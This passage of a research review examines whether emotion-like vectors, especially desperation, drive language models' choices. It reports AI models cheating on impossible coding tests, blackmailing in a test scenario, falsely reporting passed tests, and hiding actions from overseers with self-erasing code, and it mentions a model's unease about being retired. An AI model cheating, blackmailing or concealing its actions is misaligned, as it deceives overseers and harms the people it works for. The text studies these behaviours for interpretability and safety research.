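This is the clearest evidence that affect can change a model's choice separately from its tone. But it concerns valence in general, not particular emotions such as desperation. The zones were also arbitrary, so the model had no other reason to prefer one. Real tasks usually provide such reasons, which might outweigh a small influence from affect.

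The effect also doesn't require the model to treat the state as its own. When the text described visits by someone called Maya instead, steering changed the model's choice by about as much. It also changed the model's predictions of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Steering seems to have made the zone itself look good or bad to the model, much as Priolo and colleagues tried to use disgusting pictures to make decks of cards look bad.

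The effect was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mostly during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies. In Claude, by contrast, emotion vectors shifted preferences even in the base model. These results need not conflict, because Sofroniew and colleagues steered the options as the model read them in the question, while Berg and Kaiser's model had to carry the valence forward from earlier text.

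OLMo also had a tool for switching the steering off, but wasn't told what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. In one conversation, it said that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and used the tool in the same turn. However, OLMo could read the text it had produced under steering, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy writing.

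### Persistence after failure

Desperation might make an agent try harder or give up on honest methods sooner. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* tested emotion vectors in a 4-billion-parameter model that solves security exercises step by step. Adding a calm, serene or desperate vector raised the share of exercises solved by about 2 percentage points over ten runs, but all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. A placebo vector, "docile", lowered the share by 0.7 points, also within the range of chance.

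Calm and desperation point in partly opposite directions in this model, yet they had about the same small effect, whereas in Claude one raised cheating and the other lowered it. The measures also differ, since the share of exercises solved reflects ability as well as choice.

After a command failed, the agent repeated it exactly 11.7% of the time without steering and 11.5% to 15.0% of the time with steering, so the vectors hardly changed this more direct measure of persistence. Subtracting calm did far more damage. At six times the strength that made Claude cheat on every run of the summing task, it cut the agent's score by 71% at one layer. A drop that large could easily mean that the agent had lost the ability to solve the exercises, rather than that it had chosen differently.

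In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied persistence in the setting where desperation had affected Claude most. They gave an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, software repair tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to tamper with the tests. On one task, the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting desperation at a strength of 0.25 reduced this to 64%, and on a second task adding desperation increased cheating. The link between desperation and cheating therefore also appears in another company's model, though it took steering five times as strong as that listed for Claude in the table.

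Subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection with failing tests, also lowered cheating on the first task to 83%, while a random direction left it unchanged. Some of the reduction from subtracting desperation may therefore come from steering along emotion-related directions in general.

Subtracting a direction that the team calls task badness, at the same strength, reduced cheating the most, to 39%. The team calculated this direction from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, written by models told not to use emotional words. On the second task, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

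At these strengths, steering changed the model's willingness to keep trying more than it changed its understanding of the problem. The model recognised that the tests were impossible just as often in both directions. When the team subtracted task badness, in the runs that did not end in cheating, the model kept attempting honest repairs until it had used up its allowed submissions. When the team added task badness, the model abandoned honest repairs sooner, and its writing became more resigned.

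Doubling the strength of the subtraction eliminated cheating, but this is less encouraging because the model apparently no longer detected the failures that had led it to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed.

Even the moderate pushes were much larger than the changes that occur without steering. In the ten turns before the unsteered model cheated, its task badness reading rose by about a tenth of the size of the push that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used to increase cheating.

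## Is it the emotion that does the work, or something that goes with it?

Adding the desperation vector made Claude cheat and blackmail more often. But the vector comes from stories about desperate people, and those stories have other things in common besides desperation. Their characters are usually in trouble, running out of options and inclined to take drastic measures, and words like "urgent" come up often. Any of these features could have changed Claude's choices, and so could the disturbance caused by pushing the network's activations away from their normal values.

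### The situation instead of the emotion

Peiris contrasts two hypotheses. The functional-emotions hypothesis is that the model has states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour, so desperation makes it consider fewer options and favour extreme ones. The situational-context hypothesis is that the model represents its situation, including how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether the consequences are reversible, and then does whatever fits that kind of situation in its training text. On this view, steering with an emotion vector works because the vector partly overlaps with the representation of a situation, since people describe situations in emotional words.

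This explanation is possible because the characters in the stories differ in how bad their circumstances are as well as in how they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same topics for every emotion, so the vectors can't simply reflect the topics. But Claude, which wrote the stories, invented circumstances to suit each emotion. In one desperate story, a man whose old friend doesn't remember him has also lost his job and his wife. In a calm one, a basketball player whose coach gives him a new position has already been practising the skills he will need.

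The researchers checked whether the vectors carried over events from the stories. They added each of 12 vectors while asking Claude "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation. Claude still replied that it had no context, and did not make up an eviction or a lost job. The vectors therefore probably don't encode particular plots, but they could still encode a general sense of having few options left.

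Peiris takes her evidence from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In one set of tests, adding pleasant emotions led to more destructive actions, and adding unpleasant ones led to fewer. But in tasks that the model kept failing, desperation, an unpleasant state, rose before it cheated. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, restrained the model in the same way as a vector for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.

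Different emotions could also explain these results, since fear and anger have opposite effects on how people see risks. Peiris replies that this makes the emotion hypothesis hard to falsify, which is fair with 171 emotions to choose from. But her own hypothesis has a similar problem, because she describes each situation after seeing what the model did.

In another of Peiris's examples, the model could not complete a proof. The desperation reading rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell when the model settled on the trivial trick of setting the free variables to zero. It rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, then gave way to hope and satisfaction as the model presented its proof, which was wrong. Peiris finds this satisfaction hard to explain as an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. But emotions depend on how someone sees a situation, even if they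 are mistaken, and people are often pleased with wrong answers. Both hypotheses therefore predict this pattern.

She also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, adding it should have made Claude act visibly desperate. That doesn't follow, because people can do desperate things while sounding composed. She writes that steering toward desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. But in the example from the summing task, Claude cheated more often and its tone stayed calm.

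### How to separate the situation from the emotion

Peiris proposes a test based on two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so its answer would not look suspicious.

Anthropic studied these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it, so they need not choose a list of emotions in advance. Features linked to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris suggests running the emotion probes on the same episodes. If the probe readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, whatever matters for concealment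 lies outside the directions that emotion vectors cover.

In the self-erasing code example, a tool that translates activations into words described "escalating excitement" while the model built the workaround, but used only strategic language for the cover-up. Peiris expects the emotion readings to persist through both phases if the functional-emotions hypothesis is right, and to go flat during the cover-up if the situational hypothesis is right.

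This test would show whether emotion probes miss some kinds of misbehaviour, but not whether desperation causes cheating on impossible tests, because a model might hide things unemotionally and still cheat out of desperation.

A more direct test would use two directions. Let v be the desperation vector and c a direction for having few options left, both of length 1. Researchers could find c from stories whose characters are in the same predicament but feel differently about it. The desperation vector then splits into a part along c and a remainder r:

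v = (v · c)c + r

If the situation causes the cheating, adding c should increase it and adding r should not. If desperation has an effect of its own, adding r should still increase cheating.

The "task badness" direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used is similar to c. Subtracting it reduced cheating more than subtracting the desperation direction did, which gives some support to the situational account. But people in stories about tasks going badly are probably frustrated too, so this direction doesn't cleanly separate the situation from the emotion.

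The two hypotheses may also overlap. Lerner and Keltner explained the effects of fear and anger by how certain and controllable a situation seems to the person. If seeing a situation in a particular way is part of having an emotion, then desperation could consist largely of representing that time and options are running out.

### Words such as "urgent"

A vector can also affect behaviour through vocabulary. To see which words a vector makes more likely, researchers multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for the next token. The desperation vector raises the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and lowers those of "pleased" and "amusing". Steering might therefore make the model write that something is urgent, and that text might then affect what the model does next.

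A push toward emotional words can't explain the preference experiment. The researchers added the vectors only to the words that described an activity, and the model answered with the letter A or B, so making emotional words more likely would favour neither answer. Steering in the late layers also had little effect on preferences, although a push toward particular words should work well there because few layers remain to change it. Berg and Kaiser ruled out this explanation by having the model read the same text in every condition.

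Adding emotion deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, even though the ones for unpleasant emotions also raise the scores of words for the hidden emotion. Evidently, promoting emotional words is not enough to produce blackmail.

The explanation is harder to rule out for the cheating and blackmail results, because the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted. Researchers could test it by building a direction only from the output scores of words like "urgent" and checking whether this direction increases cheating as much as the desperation vector does. They could also adapt Berg and Kaiser's method to coding by adding the desperation vector while the model rereads a fixed record of its failed attempts, then removing the vector before the model chooses what to do next.

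### A push of the same size in another direction

In Claude, blackmail rose to 72% when the researchers added a desperation vector and fell to zero when they subtracted the same amount. General damage from a large disturbance can't explain these opposite effects, because it should make the model behave badly in both cases.

Many unrelated directions might also increase cheating when added and reduce it when subtracted. Steering along a large number of them would test this. Sofroniew and colleagues describe no comparison with random directions in their account of the blackmail and coding experiments or in the appendix. They did try many emotions at matched strengths, and these had different effects, which is partial evidence that the direction matters.

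Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√n. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.016, so a random push hardly affects any particular thing the model represents. A direction that represents something with no obvious connection to the task is a harder test.

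Several other teams did include comparisons of this kind:

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues removed emotion components while models judged tweets | Random removals of the same size | Removing emotion cost 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more accuracy |
| Berg and Kaiser added valence to text about one of two places | Random directions, and contrasts such as indoor versus outdoor | Valence changed the later choice much more |
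| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted desperation during an impossible repair task | A random direction, and nostalgia | Cheating fell from 97% to 64% with desperation and to 83% with nostalgia, but did not change with the random direction |
| *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* added calm, serene or desperate vectors | A "docile" vector as a placebo | No vector had a clear effect on the share of exercises solved |

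Berg and Kaiser's comparison is the most convincing, because indoor versus outdoor is a meaningful contrast that has nothing to do with good or bad. In the repair task, subtracting desperation reduced cheating by 33 points and subtracting nostalgia reduced it by 14, so up to about two-fifths of desperation's effect may not be specific to desperation. But the two emotions may be related. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted Claude's 171 vectors into ten groups, "nostalgic" and "desperate" were in the same group, along with "trapped" and "worthless". If the model in the repair task represents these emotions in a similar way, some of nostalgia's effect could come from what it shares with desperation.

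### Portraying a desperate character

A language model learns to write characters before its developers train it to be an assistant. When researchers add desperation, the model may write what a desperate character would do, just as a novelist can describe a desperate man's crime without being desperate.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept most of this description but reject the conclusion that the representations are unimportant. They reply that the assistant is itself a character, and that portraying it produces real actions, which could include sending a threatening email.

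This is a good reply if the question is whether desperation steers choices. It does not show that the model itself is in an emotional state. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, follows the philosophers Dung and Thormann in distinguishing two kinds of role-play that could explain apparent emotions in a model:

- In situational role-play, the model temporarily pretends because something in the prompt invites it to. The blackmail test could easily have this effect, since it tells the model that it is called Alex and gives it an office drama with a deadline. The coding tasks are closer to the assistant's ordinary work.
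- In persona-selection role-play, the assistant is a character that the model has learned to adopt by default, and its emotions are part of the portrayal.

Researchers can test for situational role-play by comparing the assistant's ordinary speech with its speech when a user asks it to play a character. Williams reports that the same emotion vectors are active when Claude speaks in its normal voice and when it plays a sad character. He takes this as some evidence that Claude's ordinary expressions of emotion are no more real than the acted ones.

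To test for persona-selection role-play, he suggests steering the model toward different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent. If its apparent pleasures belong to the character, the philosopher should respond more positively to abstract debate than the estate agent, but if they belong to the model, changing the character should make no difference. None of the three studies he examines in detail included this test.

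Training provides indirect evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's emotion readings just before a reply with those of the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The assistant training increased readings for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced them for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally challenging prompts (r = 0.90). When asked about being retired, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, while Claude wrote of "something unsettling about obsolescence".

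Williams thinks the consistent shift suggests that the emotional profile follows from the character the model portrays. But the average readings for "desperate" and "calm", the two emotions with the largest reported effects on cheating, hardly changed. The assistant seems to have inherited both from the model's general knowledge of characters.

Whether the emotion belongs to the character or the model could still matter in practice. If desperation comes from the character, giving the model a more patient character might reduce cheating without directly changing the desperation vector. If desperation comes from the model, a new character might change only how the model talks.

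### Keeping track of success and failure

Desperation may also be one form of a more general evaluation, such as a record of how well the model is doing. Han and colleagues looked for such an evaluation without using emotional stories. As Williams describes their study, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to move through a maze by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. At each step, the model read which emojis marked the neighbouring squares and answered with a direction. One emoji, which the researchers called Gold, earned a reward. Another, Mold, brought a penalty, and ordinary path squares brought a very small one. The model never saw these names, and the researchers chose emojis without obvious good or bad associations.

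To get a Mold vector, the researchers averaged the model's activations over routes that ended on Mold and subtracted the average for other routes. They calculated a Gold vector the same way. The two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions, so they roughly formed one axis from bad to good. The Gold end became more active after success and the Mold end after failure, including on maths and other problems unrelated to mazes.

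Adding the Mold vector made the model write more negatively, refuse more requests and become less confident in its answers. It also got stuck correcting itself, repeatedly writing that it had made a mistake. Adding the Gold vector had the opposite effects. The vectors also worked in a model that had not been trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues concluded that the training had used an existing axis. They call it a functional welfare axis and describe it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

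The Gold–Mold axis is loosely related to the emotion vectors. Gold and Mold fell on the expected sides of the emotion vectors' pleasant–unpleasant axis, but the cosine between the two axes was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way and 0 that they were unrelated. The vectors calculated from the untrained model's activations did not line up in this way, so the alignment came from what the model had learned about the rewards.

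Jiang and colleagues identified a similar state, which they describe as tracking how likely a model's current strategy is to achieve its goals. Such a state could explain some of the coding results without emotion. After several failed tests, a low estimate of success would give the model a reason to abandon the honest approach, and finding a shortcut would raise the estimate again. The desperation reading roughly fits this account, rising when the estimate would have fallen and falling when it would have risen.

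Researchers could distinguish an unpleasant emotional state from a low estimate of success by using tasks in which the user's tone doesn't match the model's performance. For example, a user might insult the model while all its tests pass, or cheerfully tell it that a failed test does not matter. The estimate of success should respond to the test results, while the emotional state might also respond to the insult.

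### Reports of happiness

Ren and colleagues studied valence using models' own reports. According to Williams, they gave each model records of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. The conversations included clerical work, creative collaboration and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers tested 56 models, some with images and sound as well as text.

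They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each experience as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. In its standard form, with independent values, the probability of preferring experience A to experience B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A averages one point more than B and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should prefer A about 76% of the time.

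The answers were reasonably consistent, and more so in larger models. In twelve open models, a probe trained on activations predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the Thurstonian model fitted to the choices (84.6%). The researchers also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after each conversation. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the values from the comparisons, which is only moderate for two measures that are supposed to capture the same thing.

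Consistent answers to a question about happiness do not show that anything like happiness produced them, because the question implies that the model can be happy and could prompt it to play a character who is. Ren and colleagues therefore also gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as less happy, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others.

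Williams considers this much closer to a test of valence, because an animal in an unpleasant situation also tries to leave. But models learn during training that some requests are inappropriate, and this knowledge could lead them both to end a conversation and to report unhappiness about it. To test this, he suggests steering along the direction the probe found while keeping the conversation the same. If the direction represents valence, steering the model toward the unhappy end should make it leave more often.

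### What valence requires

According to the evidence from all three studies, the states meet what Williams calls the thin criteria for valence. They are internal, have a positive and a negative side, and vary in strength. They also come and go as the text changes and respond to it systematically, before anyone asks the model how it feels. But a person's belief that a friend is sad could meet similar criteria, so Williams adds four thicker ones.

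Pleasant states motivate people and animals to seek more of something, and unpleasant ones motivate them to seek less. People also try to change the state itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. Williams finds little evidence for the first kind of motivation in the three studies and no test of the second. He proposes giving a model three buttons, one that raises its supposed valence, one that lowers it and one that doesn't affect it. The model would have to choose without writing anything in between, so that it couldn't judge its state from its own words.

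Berg and Kaiser's experiment in which OLMo could switch off its own steering is a partial version of this test. But OLMo could read what it had written under steering, a problem that Williams's design avoids.

Valence may help people compare very different things, such as resting and looking for food, by giving each a value on one scale. Consistent preferences don't prove that a model has such a scale internally, because researchers can fit numbers to any sufficiently consistent choices. Gilg and colleagues have stronger evidence, since steering along an internal preference direction changed which task a model chose.

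A common scale can also work through learning, with the value of one experience affecting later choices. Han and colleagues measured their axis after a result, but did not show that the model used it to choose differently next time. Williams suggests letting an untrained model explore the maze while researchers push the axis up at Gold and down at Mold, then stopping the steering to see whether the model now seeks Gold. Berg and Kaiser ran a similar experiment with two places, and their result suggests that their valence direction can affect later choices through learning, at least when the choice is simple. But Williams considers a common scale only a weak sign of valence, because brains also use scales of value that have little to do with pleasure.

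**Belonging to the self.** Being sad is different from knowing that someone else is sad. Claude represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other party's, and the two sets of representations have different effects. After a user had written "Hi, Claude", the model pleaded for help when Sofroniew and colleagues added the representation of the current speaker's fear, and offered reassurance when they added that of the other speaker's fear. But neither set is used only for the assistant, and the effect of Berg and Kaiser's steering did not depend on whose visits the text described.

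This is the criterion on which the existing evidence counts against valence, though not decisively. People also use some of the same brain mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, and something else in the model could mark an emotion as its own. Some philosophers also think any mental states would belong to the character a model produces, in which case a state could belong to the assistant character without belonging to the model.

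In people and animals, unpleasant moods draw attention to threats, bring back bad memories, make ambiguous events look worse and increase sensitivity to losses. None of the three studies tested for these effects. Williams suggests collecting ambiguous passages that a model interprets positively about half the time, then steering its supposed valence up and down. If the interpretations changed, that would be evidence that the steered state is valence, but the model could also be portraying a gloomy character, since its training text describes how such people think.

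The link between preference and pleasant emotion varies between models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotions whose readings went with liking an activity were mostly pleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues had a language model rate how pleasant each emotion is, and the ratings correlated at 0.76 with how closely the emotion's readings followed Claude's preferences. Peiris points out that in Anthropic's analysis for the Mythos Preview system card, emotion readings on preferred tasks went with arousal (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 across models) but not reliably with valence, or pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the probes were picking up engagement with the tasks more than positive feeling.

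### How a state can guide a choice without being valence

Williams describes a chess player who keeps track of how a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. Suppose she calmly judges that she is losing and therefore tries a risky attack. She would have played safely if she had thought she was winning. Her judgement is a decision input because it changed her move, even though it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

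Desperation in a language model could work the same way. It might be an estimate that honest methods will fail, or a belief about what the assistant character feels. Either could make the model more likely to cheat without being valence.

If steering worked only by promoting certain words or by disturbing the network, the experiments would provide little evidence about whether desperation guides choices. If the vector represents an estimate of success or a character's emotion, the model still has an internal state that can change what it does, and the dispute is about what to call that state. On the situational account, part of the desperation vector would influence the choice because it overlaps with the model's representation of its situation, while whatever is distinctively emotional about the vector would be a by-product.

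## Do the model's ordinary choices depend on these representations?

Steering experiments can show that changing a model's representation of desperation affects whether it cheats, without showing that its ordinary choices depend on that representation. Strong steering may push the representation far beyond its natural range, or it may act through a connection between desperation and cheating that has almost no effect in ordinary runs.

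In their work on sentiment, Khan and colleagues pushed a model's activations toward joy while it read a tweet, which made it more likely to answer "positive". Pushing toward sadness had the opposite effect. They conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions, not that it normally relies on them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to remove the state while leaving the situation unchanged.

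### Three ways to lower desperation

Subtracting a vector, ablating it and replacing its value all reduce desperation in a model that has just failed its tests, but they leave it at different levels. Suppose that a typical activation has a length of 100, and that the desperation reading is 4 after several failures and 1 in a calmer version of the same situation. These figures are invented:

| Change | Reading afterwards | What it tests |
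|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector at a strength of 0.05 | −1 | Whether pushing desperation down changes the choice |
| Ablate the vector | 0 | Whether the model can choose as usual without this direction |
| Replace the reading with the calm one | 1 | How much of the effect of failure depends on the rise in desperation |

Subtraction always removes 5 points, so here it pushes the reading well below the calm level. Cheating might then fall because desperation is unusually low, even if the rise from 1 to 4 had no effect on cheating.

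Ablation sets every emotion reading to zero, but zero is not a natural baseline. The readings are relative, so a calm model could easily have a desperation reading of −2, which ablation would raise to zero.

Replacement avoids both problems because it uses a level that the model reaches by itself. Of the three, only replacement corresponds to the "held" run in mediation analysis.

### Desperation and blackmail without steering

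Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a link between desperation and blackmail in runs they did not steer. They wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each fifty times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher desperation readings and lower calm readings. This pattern appeared both before the model had written any of its reasoning and when the team averaged the readings over the whole response.

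For readings taken before the response, the 300 runs provide only six data points, one per version, because all fifty runs of a version start from the same text and so have the same readings. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These readings also can't explain why the model blackmails in some runs of a version and not in others.

Readings during the response do vary from run to run, but they cover the text in which the model plans and writes the threat, so they could be high because the model is already blackmailing someone. As in the steered runs, the scoring missed some cases with very low calm readings, in which the model emailed the whole company about the affair.

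Six prompts can show that desperation and blackmail are related in the same direction without steering as with it. If the most dangerous prompts had the lowest desperation readings, there would be reason to doubt that pressure leads to blackmail by raising desperation. Peiris describes similar agreement for Claude Mythos Preview, where the emotions that affected destructive actions under steering had the same relationship with them in unsteered transcripts. But the six versions cannot rule out that a more threatening prompt raises desperation and separately makes blackmail more attractive.

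Comparing runs of a single prompt would be more informative. If desperation early in the model's reasoning, before any mention of a threat, predicted which runs ended in blackmail, differences between prompts could not explain the link. An intervention would still be needed, because the model might have settled on blackmail before its words showed it.

### A preference direction that Gemma can do without

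The most informative removal experiment so far involves preferences between tasks, not emotions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which task to complete from each pair they were shown. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes.

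The researchers used the choices to give each task a score, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activation at the end of the task's text. On tasks left out of training, the predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

A probe could do this just by detecting the kind of task, such as mathematics. The team therefore changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When a prompt included "you adore cheese", readings on tasks about cheese moved in line with the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). In Gemma, readings were normally higher for harmless replies than for harmful ones, but this reversed when the team prompted the model to play a sadistic character. The direction seems to track what the model currently favours, not only what the task is about.

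The team steered Gemma by adding the direction to its activations on the words describing one task and subtracting it on the words describing the other, scaled to 6% of an activation's typical length. Gemma chose the task where the direction was added about 99% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

The researchers then removed the direction from every token's activation and had Gemma choose again. Gemma made its usual choice in 98–99% of pairs, even when the direction was removed at layer 23, where steering had worked best. If Gemma's choices had depended entirely on this direction, removing it should have made them close to arbitrary, with agreement dropping towards 50%.

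The measure is a little coarse because the team ran each pair three times and recorded only the majority choice. If removing the direction had reduced how often the model chose its preferred option from 100% to 93% in every pair, the majority choice would still have been the same in about 99% of pairs. The direction could therefore be making a small contribution that the test missed.

Removing a random direction unexpectedly changed more choices than removing the preference direction. Agreement fell to between 75% and 96%, depending on the direction and layer. The comparison may not be fair, because the team matched the number of directions but not how much each removal altered the activations. Khan and colleagues found that this difference can matter a lot. In their smaller model, removing the emotion directions changed the activations about six times as much, measured by squared length,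 as removing the same number of random directions. In Gemma, the random directions may instead overlap more with whatever makes the activations large, so removing them would change the activations more.

Steering hardly worked in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and the largest swing in choices was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Making the steering up to forty times stronger did not clearly increase the swing. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's.

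This pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and other researchers have found such models harder to steer with a single direction. But the contrast shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction can change a choice.

### By-product or one of many copies

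The removal result has two main explanations. Gemma may use other information to choose, and the preference direction may only reflect the choice. In that case, steering would work through a mechanism the model rarely uses. Or the direction may be one of several that carry the preference, and the others are enough when it is removed.

An example shows how the second explanation fits both results. Suppose ten directions each favour task A over task B by one point, and the model picks the task with the higher total. Removing one direction leaves A ahead by nine points, so the choice stays the same. Pushing that same direction 12 points towards B instead puts B ahead by two, so the choice flips. Steering a direction can therefore change a choice even when removing the direction does not.

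Whether the direction is a decision input in this example depends on what we count as the state. The direction alone makes no difference to the choice, but the ten directions together determine it. Similarly, no single vote decides a committee's ten-to-nil result, but the votes together do.

Gilg and colleagues found some evidence for extra copies. They removed the preference direction from a set of Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well as the original on topics it had been trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on new topics. So the activations still contain plenty of information about preferences, but much of it seems specific to particular topics. Nobody has shown that Gemma uses this information when it chooses.

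The team thinks the simplest assumption is that the choice depends on many directions, but also accepts that removing any one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. If removing several preference directions at once changed choices much more than a random removal of the same size, that would favour redundancy. If choices still did not change, the by-product explanation would become more likely.

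A network can also rebuild a representation that researchers have removed. If they remove a representation of desperation at layer 20, layer 25 may compute it again from the failed tests described in the text. Defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis similarly proposed that patients who chose well without bodily feedback did so because their brains simulated the missing signals. In a language model, researchers can test for rebuilding by checking whether desperation is readable again in later layers.

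### Swapping whole activations

Another experiment by Gilg and colleagues comes closer to the replacement that mediation analysis requires. They showed Gemma the same pair of tasks in both orders, saved the activation from the end of one prompt, and inserted it at the same point while Gemma processed the other. If that activation encoded a decision such as "choose the second task", Gemma should now choose the task it had passed over in the first prompt, because that task is now second.

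Inserting the activation at all layers flipped the choice in 57% of about 9,600 cases. Inserting it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and stopped working at layer 35.

The activation seems to encode both the position of the preferred task and which task it is. In a smaller set of cases, the swap flipped about 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks. It flipped about 31% when the second prompt contained two completely different tasks, so only the position could carry over.

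In Gemma's late layers, the preference representation is a by-product. After layer 35, the probe could still read the model's preferences, but changing the activation there no longer changed the choice, because the model had already used the information in earlier layers.

Swapping an entire activation has the opposite weakness to removing one direction, because it transfers everything the model has computed at that point, possibly including a finished decision. If the swap flips the model's choice, the result shows that the choice passes through that point in the network, but not that liking or disliking a task produced it.

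### Why a test of sentiment is not a test of choice

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports a much larger effect of removal. Radwan averaged a model's activations over about fifty short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral state, then found the direction along which the nine averages differed most, which runs roughly from negative to positive. Removing this direction throughout the network lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one point on average.

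The drop in Qwen3-8B took accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. But this was the accuracy of a separate classifier, not of the model itself. Radwan trained the classifier on the models' unaltered activations and then tested it on activations without the valence direction. The classifier depended on that direction, but the model might have used other information to judge the same reviews. Radwan writes that his results are consistent with the direction being a mediator but do not isolate one.

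Khan and colleagues scored the models' own answers. Removing all the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points in their two models, but matched random removals lowered it nearly as much, so most of the loss came from the size of the change.

Even a large loss in the model's own accuracy would be little evidence about its choices, because judging whether a review is positive requires understanding emotional language. A coding agent could need its representation of desperation to understand a desperate email and still not use it when deciding whether to cheat.

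### What experiments on agents have tested

No published experiment appears to have ablated an emotion vector in an agent, or held it at its calm level, and then measured the agent's choices. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues came close when they subtracted desperation during software repairs, but they subtracted a fixed amount instead of holding it at its natural calm level.

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered small models as they made decisions in games. Adding happiness or surprise tended to increase trust, sharing or cooperation, and adding anger or disgust tended to increase avoidance or punishment. But the effects varied widely between models and games. Some Qwen models shifted much as people do, while Gemma's decisions changed but showed almost no overall shift in the human direction. In some games the effects were the reverse of what people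 would expect.

This is another reason to measure dependence separately for each model and task. A vector that has no consistent effect when researchers add it might still affect choices at its natural level, and a strong effect in one game may not carry over to another.

### A swap experiment for the coding test

The missing experiment would hold desperation at its calm level and change nothing else about the failed tests. Researchers outside Anthropic could run it, because open models have emotion vectors too. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found vectors in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whose main direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.76 and 0.83. In Gemma, valence was clear in the early layers but faded in the later ones, so anyone running the experiment would need to choose the layers separately for each model.

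The experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose impossible coding tasks on which the model cheats sometimes but not always. If it always cheats, a small effect of desperation may not show.
2. Write two records of earlier work for each task, equal in length. In the pressured record, the agent has failed the impossible test five times. In the calm record, it has solved four other problems and then failed the impossible test once. Both records end with the same failed test and the same opportunity to cheat. Neither contains emotional language, so that the words themselves do not carry desperation into the next step.
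3. Find the desperation vector from unrelated stories. Check that its reading is higher in the pressured record and that this record leads to more cheating. If either check fails, there is nothing to mediate.
4. Run the model many times from each record without changing anything. Save the desperation readings from the calm runs at every layer the swap will cover.
5. Run the model from the pressured record again, but replace its desperation readings with the calm ones. Continue until it has either cheated or reported that the test is impossible.
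6. Do the reverse, inserting the pressured readings into runs from the calm record. This shows whether a natural rise in desperation is enough to increase cheating without the repeated failures.

If v is the desperation vector scaled to length 1 and d₀ is the calm reading, the swap in the fifth step changes an activation h to:

h′ = h + (d₀ − h · v)v

The new reading is exactly d₀, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. Where the two records share an ending, the calm reading can come from the matching token. Once the model starts writing, the runs will differ, so the researchers would have to average over the calm runs.

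Researchers would also have to decide when to start holding desperation at its calm level, because the model can retrieve traces of desperation from earlier tokens. They could run one version that holds it there only during the next step, and another that does so from the first failure onwards. Comparing the two would show how much of the effect comes from desperation at the moment of choice and how much comes from the earlier traces.

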